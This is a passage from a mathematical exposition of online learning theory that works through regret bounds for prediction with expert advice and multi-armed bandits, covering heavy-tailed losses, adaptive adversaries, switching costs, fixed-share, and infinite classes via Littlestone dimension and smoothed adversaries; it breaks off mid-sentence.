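Feedback can also fall between the bandit and full-feedback settings. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a model by Mannor and Shamir in which pulling an arm also reveals the losses of its neighbours in a graph. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax regret is $\sqrt{\alpha T}$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the largest set of arms in which no two are neighbours. The learner has full feedback when all arms are neighbours ($\alpha=1$) and ordinary bandit feedback when none are ($\alpha=K$).

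The number of options has very different effects at the two extremes. The figures below are for 10,000 rounds, and the lower bounds come from the comparison of $K+1$ worlds above.

| Options | Full feedback: exponential weights guarantee | Bandit feedback: no learner can guarantee less than | Bandit feedback: EXP3 guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 64 | 679 |
| 100 | 152 | 245 | 3,035 |
| 1,000 | 186 | 786 | nothing useful |
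| 10,000 | 215 | 2,400 | nothing useful |

The regret bound grows with the square root of $\ln N$ under full feedback and with the square root of $K$ under bandit feedback. With full feedback, the number of experts can therefore grow like any fixed power of $T$ and regret per round still tends to zero. With bandit feedback, worst-case regret is already proportional to $T$ once there are as many unrelated arms as rounds. When a seller approximates the interval of all prices by a finer and finer grid, the extra prices add little regret if customers reveal the most they would pay, but add a lot if the seller sees only the revenue from the posted price and treats the prices as unrelated.

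## What the finite guarantees assume besides finiteness

The guarantees so far also restrict the environment by assuming that losses lie in a known range and do not depend on the learner's earlier choices. The benchmark is also restricted to a single fixed option.

### Losses without a known bound

Suppose there are two experts and no limit on their losses. In the first round, the learner gives at least one of them probability 1/2 or more. If that expert loses $M$ and all other losses in the game are zero, the regret is at least $M/2$. Since $M$ can be arbitrarily large, no bound that depends only on $T$ and $N$ can hold.

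A learner that knows $M$ can rescale the losses. Several algorithms work without knowing $M$, but their regret bounds include the largest loss as a separate term. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven, 2025) shows that this term can exceed $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Suppose each of the $NT$ losses in the game is $\sqrt{NT}$ with probability $1/(NT)$ and zero otherwise. The mean squared loss is 1, but the largest loss is on average at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{NT}$. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this lower bound is 1,581, whereas $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ is 263. The paper's algorithms shrink or ignore extreme losses when updating the weights. If the mean squared loss is at most $\theta$, which the learner need not know, their regret is of order $\sqrt{\theta T\ln N}$.

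Some quantities, such as financial returns, can have tails too heavy for a useful bound on the mean square. In October 2026, Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, settled what a learner can guarantee if only $\mathbb{E}|\ell_t(i)|^{1+\epsilon}\le\theta$ for some $\epsilon$ with $0<\epsilon\le1$. The minimax pseudo-regret is of order

$$(\theta T)^{\frac{1}{1+\epsilon}}(\ln N)^{\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}} .$$

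For $\epsilon=1$ this is $\sqrt{\theta T\ln N}$ again. For $\epsilon=1/2$ it grows like $T^{2/3}$, and as $\epsilon$ approaches zero the growth becomes nearly linear.

In the lower bound, one expert never loses, but the learner doesn't know which. Every other expert loses a large amount $B$ with small probability $q$ in each round, where $qB^{1+\epsilon}=\theta$. The learner can rule out an expert only after it loses. After $t$ rounds about $N(1-q)^t$ inferior experts have not yet lost, so the learner needs about $\ln N/q$ rounds to find the best one. Until then it loses about $qB$ per round, or $B\ln N$ in total. Setting $q=\ln N/T$ makes the search last all $T$ rounds and gives the rate above. For 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and $\theta=1$, $B\ln N$ is 263 if $\epsilon=1$ and 884 if $\epsilon=1/2$.

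The matching algorithm needs neither $\epsilon$ nor $\theta$. Like the older algorithm of Moulin and colleagues, it keeps a running scale that determines which losses count as extreme and how fast the weights change. The older scale adds up squared regrets, so one rare spike inflates it and makes the weights change too slowly afterwards. Shibukawa and Ito instead increase the scale $s$ in proportion to $\min\{x^2/s,\,|x|\}$ when the regret in a round is $x$. This minimum is quadratic for ordinary values but only linear for spikes. It never exceeds $|x|^{1+\epsilon}/s^\epsilon$, whatever $\epsilon$ is, so the proof can use any moment bound that holds.

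Bandit learners cannot adapt in this way without further assumptions. Shibukawa and Ito cite a proof by Genalti and colleagues that, without such assumptions, a learner must know both $\epsilon$ and $\theta$ to match the best rate for heavy-tailed rewards.

Even when rewards are bounded, a bandit learner that does not know the bound has weaker guarantees. Suppose one arm has mean 0.6 and another has mean 0.5. If rewards could lie outside $[0,1]$, the second arm might also give a reward of 200.5 once in a thousand pulls, which would raise its mean to 0.7. The learner would need about a thousand pulls of that arm to detect this, and more to rule out rarer and larger rewards. Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, prove a trade-off. If a learner guarantees regret of order $T^\alpha$ times the unknown range, its regret on every fixed problem with an inferior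 arm grows at least like $T^{1-\alpha}$. A worst-case guarantee of order $\sqrt T$ therefore rules out logarithmic regret. They also give a strategy that attains the trade-off for every $\alpha$ in $[1/2, 1)$.

### When the environment reacts

In the following game, the learner's first choice fixes all later losses. The options form two groups, A and B, and every option has loss 0 in the first round. In each later round, every option has loss 1 if the learner's first choice came from A, and loss 0 if it came from B. Because the adversary knows the learner's rule, it can label the groups so that the first choice comes from A with probability at least 1/2.

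The learner's expected loss is then at least $(T-1)/2$, whereas a learner that had played an option from group B in every round would have had zero loss. The first learner's standard regret is still zero, because all options have the same loss in every round.

Policy regret counts this difference. Write $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for the loss in round $t$ as a function of all choices so far. Then policy regret is

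$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right]-\min_a\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(a,\dots,a),$$

whereas standard regret would compare with $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)$, the loss of a learner that swaps its choice in round $t$ only. The two agree when the adversary is oblivious.

In the game above, policy regret is at least $(T-1)/2$ for every learner. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove the linear lower bound in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* with an adversary that punishes one particular first choice. They also describe an attack on EXP3 that sets each arm's loss equal to EXP3's current probability of pulling it. EXP3 moves towards choosing arms uniformly and keeps losing about $1/K$ per round, while the total loss from playing one arm throughout grows more slowly than $T$.

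Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the environment forgets. Suppose the loss depends only on the current choice and the previous $m$ choices, as when customers remember last week's prices but not last year's. The learner can then divide the game into batches of $\tau$ rounds, play one option throughout each batch, and treat the batch's average loss as a single observation. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the losses are those of a learner that had always played that option. If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

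$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau .$$

For EXP3, $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt J$, so the first term grows like $\sqrt{T\tau}$ while the second falls like $T/\tau$. They balance when $\tau$ is of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

This rate is nearly unavoidable, even with full feedback. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, prove this for $m=2$, allowing the range of the losses to drift, by reducing the problem to a bandit problem with switching costs. The adversary can base each round's loss on the learner's previous choice, adding a penalty if that choice was a switch. Every current option then has the same loss, so full feedback reveals no more than bandit feedback.

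### The cost of switching

Adding 1 to the loss for each change of option is a mild form of memory, since only the previous choice matters. With full feedback, the regret bound still grows as $\sqrt T$. For losses between 0 and 1, exponential weights move at most $\eta/2$ of the total probability between experts each round. The learner can therefore keep its current expert between redraws, which are needed at most $\eta T/2$ times in expectation. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, switching adds at most about 118 in expectation to a regret bound of 59.

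The method fails for EXP3, whose loss estimates are unbiased only if the learner draws a new arm from the current probabilities in every round. No other bandit algorithm can restore the $\sqrt T$ rate. To see why, suppose the losses of two arms follow the same random walk, with one arm always lower by $T^{-1/3}$. A learner that stays on one arm sees only the walk, so it must compare losses just before and after a switch to learn which arm is better. Each comparison has noise of order 1, while the difference to be detected is only $T^{-1/3}$. The learner therefore needs about $T^{2/3}$ switches, and the fees add up to order $T^{2/3}$. If it switches less, it loses $T^{-1/3}$ in a constant fraction of the $T$ rounds, which also adds up to order $T^{2/3}$.

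An ordinary random walk drifts as far as $\sqrt T$, so this argument does not cover losses in $[0,1]$. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, replace the ordinary walk with one that takes steps on many time scales. The value in round $t$ is fresh noise plus the value in an earlier round, whose number is $t$ with the last 1 in its binary form changed to 0. Round 180 thus builds on round 176, which builds on round 160. Each value stays bounded because it is a sum of at most $\log_2 T+1$ noise terms. Each switch reveals little because it separates only about that many rounds from the ones they build on.

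| Environment | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Oblivious, with a fee per switch | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers the last $m\ge2$ choices | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers everything | $T$ | $T$ |

The table gives the growth of the best guaranteed policy regret for a fixed number of options, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the bandit with a unit fee, Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact order in November 2026:

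$$\min\left\{T,\ \frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\ln^{2/3}(2+T/K)}\right\}.$$

The logarithm in the denominator means that playing one arm throughout each batch is slightly suboptimal. Gan's learner usually switches between two arms at a random moment within each batch and compares their average losses over 1, 2, 4 and more rounds on either side of the switch. Averaging these comparisons gives the most weight to observations near the switch and reduces the noise from drift common to both arms. The improvement matters mainly for theory because the explicit constant is 310, so with two arms the bound drops below $T$ only after about 400,000 rounds.

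A learner needs far fewer switches when losses are independent draws from fixed distributions. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir show that order $\ln\ln T$ switches are then enough to keep regret within a tiny factor of $\sqrt T$. The adversary's advantage comes from losses that depend on one another over time.

### A benchmark that may change

Suppose every customer will pay at most 0.50 for the first 5,000 days and 1.00 for the next 5,000. The fixed prices 0.50 and 1.00 each earn 5,000 in total, while switching from 0.50 to 1.00 after day 5,000 would earn 7,500. Exponential weights have little regret here but earn only about 5,000, because the price 0.50 leads by 2,500 after the first half and the price 1.00 needs the entire second half to catch up.

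Fixed-share, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998, prevents such leads from growing too large. After each exponential update, the learner redistributes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the probability equally among all experts:

$$p_{t+1}(i)=(1-\alpha)\,v_{t+1}(i)+\frac{\alpha}{N},$$

where $v_{t+1}(i)$ is the probability that the exponential update alone would give.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, start their proof from a bound on the learner's expected loss in a single round, which holds for every expert $i$:

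$$\bar\ell_t\le \ell_t(i)+\frac1\eta\ln\frac{v_{t+1}(i)}{p_t(i)}+\frac\eta8 .$$

Without sharing, $v_{t+1}=p_{t+1}$, so the logarithms telescope and give the usual bound. With sharing, $p_{t+1}(i)$ is at least $(1-\alpha)v_{t+1}(i)$, and each round in which the benchmark stays with the same expert adds at most $\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$ to the sum of logarithms. When the benchmark moves to another expert, that expert has probability at least $\alpha/N$, so the sum grows by at most $\ln(N/\alpha)$. The price per switch is therefore

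$$\frac1\eta\ln\frac N\alpha .$$

Against every sequence of experts with $m\ge1$ switches, setting $\alpha=m/(T-1)$ and choosing the best $\eta$ gives a shifting regret of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac T2\left((m+1)\ln N+m\ln\frac{T-1}{m}+m\right)} .$$

With two prices and one switch, this is about 241, so the seller's expected earnings are at least 7,259. The price 1.00 becomes the more probable of the two within 206 days of the change.

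With 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and nine switches, the bound is 840, and each switch accounts for about 41 of it. The bound would fall to 588 if the learner knew when the best expert changes and ran exponential weights separately on ten equal segments.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues show that the same rule, with $\eta$ and $\alpha$ tuned to a length $\tau$, also has regret of at most $\sqrt{\tfrac\tau2\ln(eN\tau)}$ against the best fixed expert on any interval of at most $\tau$ rounds. For 1,000 experts and $\tau = 1{,}000$, this bound is about 86.

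Under full feedback, a learner can compete with a benchmark that changes experts even when the learner is charged a fee for switching. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) shows that, for losses in $[0,1]$, the absolute changes in the fixed-share probabilities in one round add up to at most $\eta+2\alpha$, so the learner rarely has to change experts. For bandits, the EXP3 variant EXP3.S has regret of order $\sqrt{KmT\ln(KT)}$ against sequences with $m$ switches.

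### The same premises on a continuous set

These premises are all still necessary when the options form an interval. An adversary can assign one loss to all prices below 0.50 and a different loss to the rest. This reduces the interval to two options, so the examples above still apply. In the game decided by the first choice, even if the learner draws its first price from a non-atomic distribution, so that each single price has probability zero, one of the two halves has probability at least 1/2.

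Batching, the fix for bounded memory, also carries over to continuous sets, because it turns any regret bound of order $T^q$ into a policy regret bound of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$ regardless of the number of options. Arora, Dekel and Tewari apply it to bandits with convex losses on a continuous set, where a known rate of $T^{3/4}$ becomes $T^{4/5}$.

Fixed-share's guarantee does not carry over directly to infinite sets, because its penalty per switch, $\ln(N/\alpha)/\eta$, grows without limit as $N$ does. For suitably curved losses, however, *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) establishes a shifting regret of order $m\ln(T/m)$ with infinitely many experts, against a benchmark with $m$ segments.

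## Infinitely many options without added structure

The regret bounds for exponential weights and EXP3 contain $\ln N$ and $K$, so they become infinite when there are infinitely many options. A different analysis gives sublinear regret bounds on some infinite sets, but on others no learner can keep its regret below a constant fraction of $T$, even with full feedback.

### Where the finite proofs fail

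Exponential weights can start from any probability distribution $\pi$ over the experts. The total weight then starts at 1, and expert $i$ alone holds $\pi(i)e^{-\eta L_T(i)}$ at the end. The rest of the proof stays the same, so the regret relative to expert $i$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{\pi(i)}+\frac{\eta T}{8} .$$

With $N$ equal weights, this is the earlier bound. If the options are instead all prices between 0 and 1 and $\pi$ is uniform, the sum over experts becomes an integral. The half of the proof that uses Hoeffding's lemma still works, but the other half fails because each price has $\pi(a)=0$, so the best price contributes nothing to the total weight.

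Comparing the learner with a distribution $q$ over the options, instead of with one option, shows how much of the bound survives. Jensen's inequality gives

$$\ln\int e^{-\eta L_T(a)}\,d\pi(a)\ \ge\ -\eta\,\mathbb E_{a\sim q}[L_T(a)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb E_q[\ln(dq/d\pi)]$ is the relative entropy, the general form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the Lai-Robbins bound. The learner's regret relative to the average loss under $q$ is therefore at most $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)/\eta+\eta T/8$. If $q$ spreads its probability over a short interval of prices, the relative entropy is finite. If $q$ puts all its probability on the best price and $\pi$ is non-atomic, it is infinite.

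The bandit proofs fail even earlier with infinitely many arms, because UCB1 begins by pulling every arm once and the variance term in EXP3's proof can be as large as the number of arms, $K$.

No learner can guarantee sublinear regret against an arbitrary infinite set of experts, even if the set is countable and the learner has full feedback. Suppose each expert loses 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, independently of the other experts and in every round. Any learner then has an expected loss of $0.99T$. Each expert avoids loss in all $T$ rounds with probability $0.01^T$, which is positive, so with probability 1 at least one of the infinitely many experts has zero total loss. The expected regret is therefore $0.99T$, and replacing 0.99 with a probability closer to 1 brings it arbitrarily close to $T$.

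### Unequal weights on a countable set

A learner can still do well against each individual expert on a countable list. It gives expert $i$ a starting weight $p_i>0$, with weights that sum to 1, such as $p_i=1/(i(i+1))$, which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. With $\eta=\sqrt{8/T}$, the regret relative to expert $i$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac T8}\left(1+\ln\frac1{p_i}\right).$$

Over 10,000 rounds, this bound is 60 for the first expert, 524 for the thousandth and 1,012 for the millionth. A learner that tuned $\eta$ to the thousandth expert could lower its bound from 524 to 263, but it doesn't know in advance which expert will be best.

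In *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts*, Chernov and Vovk (2010) avoid this choice by mixing many learning rates. For forecasting games with finitely many possible outcomes and convex, bounded losses, their learner's regret relative to expert $i$ is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln(1/p_i)}+7\sqrt T$, for all $i$ and $T$ at once. This bound grows more slowly than the simple one as $p_i$ shrinks, but its constants are larger. Over 10,000 rounds, with the weights above, it is smaller than the simple bound only from about the 80-trillionth expert onwards.

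Under either bound, regret per round against each fixed expert tends to zero as $T$ grows. But the weights sum to 1, so they must tend to zero along the list, and $\ln(1/p_i)$ has no upper limit. For any given $T$, the bound is therefore useless for all experts far enough down the list. The coin-flipping adversary relies on these experts. If every loss is a fair coin flip, the first expert with zero total loss is typically near position $2^T$, where $\ln(1/p_i)$ is about $1.39T$. Even with $\eta$ tuned to that expert, the bound is $0.83T$, which is consistent with the regret of $T/2$ that the adversary forces.

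### Competing with the best fraction

On a continuum, no starting distribution gives every option positive weight. A learner can instead aim to do as well as the best 1 per cent of options. Let $L_T^\varepsilon$ be a loss that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the options, measured by $\pi$, do not exceed. The learner's total loss minus $L_T^\varepsilon$ is its $\varepsilon$-quantile regret. Together these good options hold at least $\varepsilon e^{-\eta L_T^\varepsilon}$ of the weight at the end, so the usual proof bounds the quantile regret by

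$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\eta T}{8},$$

or $\sqrt{\tfrac12T\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ with the best $\eta$. For the best 1 per cent of all prices over 10,000 rounds this is 152, the same as for the best of 100 experts. Chernov and Vovk accordingly call $1/\varepsilon$ the effective number of experts. Their motivation was a finite list in which many experts give identical advice under different names, so that the nominal number exaggerates the difficulty.

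A learner seldom knows which $\varepsilon$ will matter. In 2009 Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu introduced NormalHedge, which handles all values at once, although its bound still depends weakly on $N$. Chernov and Vovk removed $N$ from the bound. Negrea, Campolongo and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimal Quantile and Semi-Adversarial Regret via Root-Logarithmic Regularizers*, extended such guarantees to uncountable sets with any starting distribution. Their rule gives option $a$ a density, relative to $\pi$, of

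$$\exp\left\{\tfrac12\big(k-\eta L(a)\big)_+^2\right\}-1,$$

where $L(a)$ is the option's past loss, the subscript $+$ replaces negative values by zero, and $k$ makes the total probability 1. Options with large enough losses get no probability at all. For losses in $[0,1]$, the regret relative to $q$ is at most

$$2\sqrt{(T+1)\,(1+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi))}+\sqrt{8T} .$$

If $q$ is $\pi$ restricted to the best fraction $\varepsilon$, then $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. When $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent and there are 10,000 rounds, the bound is 756, about five times the bound for a learner that knows $\varepsilon$. Negrea and colleagues also proved that regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ is optimal for finite sets. They conjecture that exponential weights cannot achieve it for all $\varepsilon$ simultaneously.

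The guarantee is more useful the closer the best 1 per cent of options come to the best single option. If every customer will pay up to 0.80, the prices from 0.79 to 0.80 make up 1 per cent of the interval, and each earns at most 0.01 less per sale than the best price. With arbitrary losses, one option may do well while all its neighbours do badly, so the best 1 per cent may fall far short of the best option.

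### One good arm among uncountably many

Let the arms be the points of $[0,1]$. One unknown arm $x^*$ gives reward 1 in every round, and all others give 0. Under bandit feedback, a learner that has not found $x^*$ has seen only zeros, so its next choice depends only on its own random draws. If the environment draws $x^*$ uniformly before the game, each of the $T$ points the learner tries equals $x^*$ with probability zero, so the learner almost surely receives no reward and has regret $T$. The same happens for almost every fixed $x^*$, because a learner can choose only countably many points with positive probability in $T$ rounds.

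If the good arm is equally likely to be any of the $K$ arms, a learner can do no better than try them one after another, which takes $(K-1)/2$ failed pulls on average. For 1,000 arms that is about 500. With a million arms and 10,000 rounds, the learner has a 1 per cent chance of finding the good arm.

With full feedback, the learner sees the reward of every arm after the first round, and playing $x^*$ from then on gives a regret of at most 1. Exponential weights starting from the uniform distribution still have a regret of $T$, though zero quantile regret, because all points except one have the same loss and the weights therefore stay uniform.

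### Thresholds, where full feedback doesn't help

In the rain example, suppose the learner sees the morning's humidity $x_t$, a number between 0 and 1, before forecasting. Each $\theta$ in $(0,1]$ defines an expert that predicts rain exactly when $x_t\ge\theta$. A wrong forecast has a loss of 1. After each day the learner knows whether it rained and can work out every expert's loss.

The adversary tracks the interval of thresholds that have made no mistake so far. Each day it sets the humidity to the midpoint of that interval and tosses a fair coin to decide whether it rains.

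| Day | Humidity | Coin | Thresholds without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | rain | above 0, up to 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | dry | above 1/4, up to 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | dry | above 3/8, up to 1/2 |
| 4 | 7/16 | rain | above 3/8, up to 7/16 |

Whichever way the coin lands, half of the interval remains. After $T$ days the remaining interval has length $2^{-T}$, and every threshold in it has made no mistakes. The learner cannot predict a fair coin better than chance, so its expected number of mistakes, and therefore its expected regret, is $T/2$. The adversary ignores the learner's forecasts, so it could fix the whole sequence beforehand.

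With 1,024 equally spaced thresholds, the adversary could do this for only ten days before a single threshold remained, which matches the halving algorithm's limit of $\log_2 N$ mistakes. On the full interval, the adversary can continue indefinitely. The quantile bound is consistent with this example because the perfect thresholds make up a fraction $2^{-T}$ of the interval, which makes the bound $\sqrt{\tfrac12T\ln 2^T}$, or about $0.59T$.

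*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) uses thresholds as its standard case of a class that is easy to learn from independent data and impossible to learn from adversarial data. The number of thresholds alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because on any $T$ humidities they produce at most $T+1$ different sequences of forecasts. A learner given the humidities before the game could run exponential weights on one threshold for each sequence, with a regret of at most 215 over 10,000 days. The adversary wins because it chooses tomorrow's humidity after today's coin toss, and the learner cannot tell in advance which $T+1$ thresholds will matter.

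### Littlestone dimension

The adversary's plan is a binary tree. The top node holds the first input, and each node has two branches, one for each label, leading to the next input. A class of yes-or-no experts shatters a tree if, for every path from the top to the bottom, some expert predicts all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the depth of the deepest complete tree that it shatters.

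Bisection produces shattered trees of every depth, so thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension. A shattered tree of depth $d$ needs a different expert for each of its $2^d$ paths, so $N$ experts have dimension at most $\log_2 N$. Some uncountable classes also have small dimension. Suppose each $a\in[0,1]$ has an expert that predicts 1 at $a$ and 0 at every other point of $[0,1]$. Once the label 1 has occurred, at most one expert can still be perfect, so no tree of depth 2 is shattered and the dimension is 1.

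If some expert is perfect, the best mistake bound for a deterministic learner is the Littlestone dimension $d$. Littlestone proved this result, and *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) restates it. The adversary can force $d$ mistakes by walking down a shattered tree and always choosing the label that the learner did not predict. The learner can keep to $d$ mistakes by splitting the experts that are still perfect into two groups, according to whether they predict 0 or 1 on the new input, and following the group with the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension $d$, because joining their trees under the new input would give a shattered tree of depth $d+1$. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the surviving class by at least 1.

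A reduction to finitely many experts covers the case where nobody is perfect. For every set of at most $d$ rounds, create a simulated expert that runs the learner just described but, in the rounds of that set, predicts the opposite label and updates as if that label were correct. Take any original expert. If its own predictions were the true labels, the learner would err at most $d$ times, so the simulated expert with exactly those rounds reproduces the original's predictions. There are

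$$\sum_{i=0}^d\binom Ti$$

simulated experts, and exponential weights can run on all of them. The regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\ln T}$. With $d=1$ and 10,000 rounds there are 10,001 simulated experts, and the bound is 215, although the original class is uncountable.

For the lower bound, the adversary divides the game into $d$ blocks. In each block it repeats one input from a shattered tree, tosses a coin for every label, and at the end takes the branch with the majority label. Within a block this is Cover's game with two experts, so the learner's regret is about $0.399\sqrt{T/d}$. The total over $d$ blocks is about $0.399\sqrt{dT}$.

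Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz published both bounds in 2009, leaving a gap of a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$ between them. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) closed the gap by proving that the minimax regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$. The proof concerns sampling from a stream whose next item may depend on which earlier items entered the sample. When the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a random sample of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ items represents the frequency of every set in the class to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, however long the stream is. When the dimension is infinite, no fixed sample size is enough.

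Finite Littlestone dimension is thus sufficient and necessary for sublinear regret. If the dimension is infinite, the class shatters a tree of depth $T$ for every $T$, and coin-flip labels along its paths force a regret of $T/2$ even though some expert makes no mistakes.

The better-known VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a single humidity can receive either label, but no threshold labels the lower of two humidities rainy and the higher one dry. A learner can succeed on inputs drawn independently from one distribution exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, point out that the Littlestone dimension reduces to the VC dimension if all nodes at the same depth of the tree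 must hold the same input, which prevents the adversary from reacting to earlier labels.

| Experts on $[0,1]$ | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Regret, independent inputs | Regret, adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 1 at a single point | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Thresholds | 1 | infinite | $\sqrt T$ | $T$ |
| All yes-or-no rules | infinite | infinite | $T$ | $T$ |

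The regret columns give the growth rate of the best guarantee, ignoring logarithmic factors.

With two labels, bandit feedback is as good as full feedback, because a learner that sees only whether it was right can infer the correct label. This is no longer true with infinitely many labels, since a wrong guess rules out only one of them. The single good arm is an example, with one repeated input and a label for every point of $[0,1]$. According to *Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback* (2023), finite Littlestone dimension still determines what a learner can achieve with full feedback even when the number of labels is unlimited, but bandit feedback requires a different dimension. A later section covers general tests for bandit problems.

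### Real-valued losses

When losses can take any value in an interval, an expert can be slightly better than another on a given input, and counting perfect experts is no longer enough. Rakhlin and colleagues measure instead how well a class can match random signs. Let $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_T$ be independent fair signs, $+1$ or $-1$, that also choose the path through a tree $\mathbf z$, and let $\mathbf z_t(\epsilon)$ be the input at depth $t$ on that path. The sequential Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal G$ of functions is

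$$\mathfrak R_T(\mathcal G)=\sup_{\mathbf z}\ \mathbb E\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\epsilon_t\,g(\mathbf z_t(\epsilon))\right].$$

The sequential Rademacher complexity of thresholds with values $\pm1$ is 1, the largest possible value, because for any sequence of signs, some threshold matches every sign along the corresponding path of the bisecting tree. For a finite class $\mathcal G$ with values between $-1$ and 1, the complexity is at most $\sqrt{2\ln|\mathcal G|/T}$.

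If $\mathcal G$ contains the loss functions of the experts, the minimax regret is at most $2T\,\mathfrak R_T(\mathcal G)$. The proof shows that a learner with this guarantee exists but doesn't construct one. It first uses a minimax theorem, which needs some compactness, to reverse the order of play. The adversary then announces the distribution of its next move, and the learner picks the option with the smallest expected loss, which is no larger than the expected loss of any fixed expert. Regret can then arise only if some expert's actual total loss falls below the sum of its expected losses. The proof introduces random signs to bound the largest such shortfall over all experts. For $N$ experts with losses in $[0,1]$, the bound is $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, twice the bound for exponential weights.

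The sequential fat-shattering dimension is the real-valued counterpart of the Littlestone dimension. At scale $\alpha$, it is the largest depth of a tree that the class shatters. A class shatters a tree at this scale if each node can be given a reference value such that, for every path, some function in the class is at least $\alpha/2$ above the value at each node where the path branches one way and at least $\alpha/2$ below it where the path branches the other way. Real-valued forecasts allow sublinear regret exactly when this dimension is finite for every $\alpha>0$, as summarised in *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025).

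Suppose each expert's forecast rises linearly from 0 to 1 between humidity $\theta$ and $\theta+0.1$ instead of jumping. Two experts can then differ by 0.1 on some input only if their values of $\theta$ differ by at least 0.01. A tree shattered at scale $\alpha=0.1$ needs a different expert for each path, with values of $\theta$ at least 0.01 apart, so it has at most 101 paths and its depth is at most 6. The adversary can keep bisecting, but the remaining experts' forecasts soon become nearly identical.

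For logarithmic loss an infinite class can cost very little. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2001), in *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors*, divide the class into small cells, use the minimax forecaster within each cell, and combine these forecasters with exponential weights. With $N(\varepsilon)$ cells of radius $\varepsilon$, the regret is at most

$$\ln N(\varepsilon)+24\int_0^\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln N(\delta)}\,d\delta .$$

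The first term is the regret from having to find the right cell, and the second is the regret from differences between the experts in that cell. The distance between two experts is the square root of the sum, over all rounds, of the squared largest difference between their log-probabilities. This requires probabilities bounded away from zero. For a class smoothly parametrized by $k$ numbers, the leading term is $\tfrac k2\ln T$. For coins of unknown bias, $k=1$ and this term is about 4.6 after 10,000 tosses.

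### Smoothed adversaries

To bisect for 10,000 days, the adversary has to set the humidity to 10,000 binary digits. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries*, asked what happens if nature adds a little noise to its choice. If the noise is uniform on an interval of width $\gamma$, the minimax regret for thresholds is at most

$$2+\sqrt{2T\big(4\ln T+\ln(1/\gamma)\big)} .$$

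For 10,000 days and $\gamma=0.01$, this is 912, compared with 5,000 without noise. For $\gamma=10^{-6}$ it is 1,009, and it stays below 5,000 until $\gamma$ falls to about $10^{-526}$.

The proof divides $[0,1]$ into $T^3/\gamma$ equal bins. A given pair of noisy humidities falls into the same bin with probability at most about $1/T^3$, and there are fewer than $T^2/2$ pairs, so with probability close to 1 no bin contains more than one humidity. The thresholds at the bin edges then reproduce the forecasts of every possible threshold. The learner can run exponential weights on this finite set, and the logarithm of its size is only $3\ln T+\ln(1/\gamma)$. The adversary can still bisect for the first few days, but with $\gamma=0.01$ the remaining interval is narrower than the noise after seven days.

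The usual definition today lets the adversary choose a distribution instead of a point. A distribution is $\sigma$-smooth if its density is at most $1/\sigma$ times that of the uniform distribution. With $\sigma=1$ the inputs are independent uniform draws, and as $\sigma$ tends to zero the adversary regains its full freedom. Labels remain arbitrary. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that for any class of VC dimension $d$ the minimax regret is at most of order

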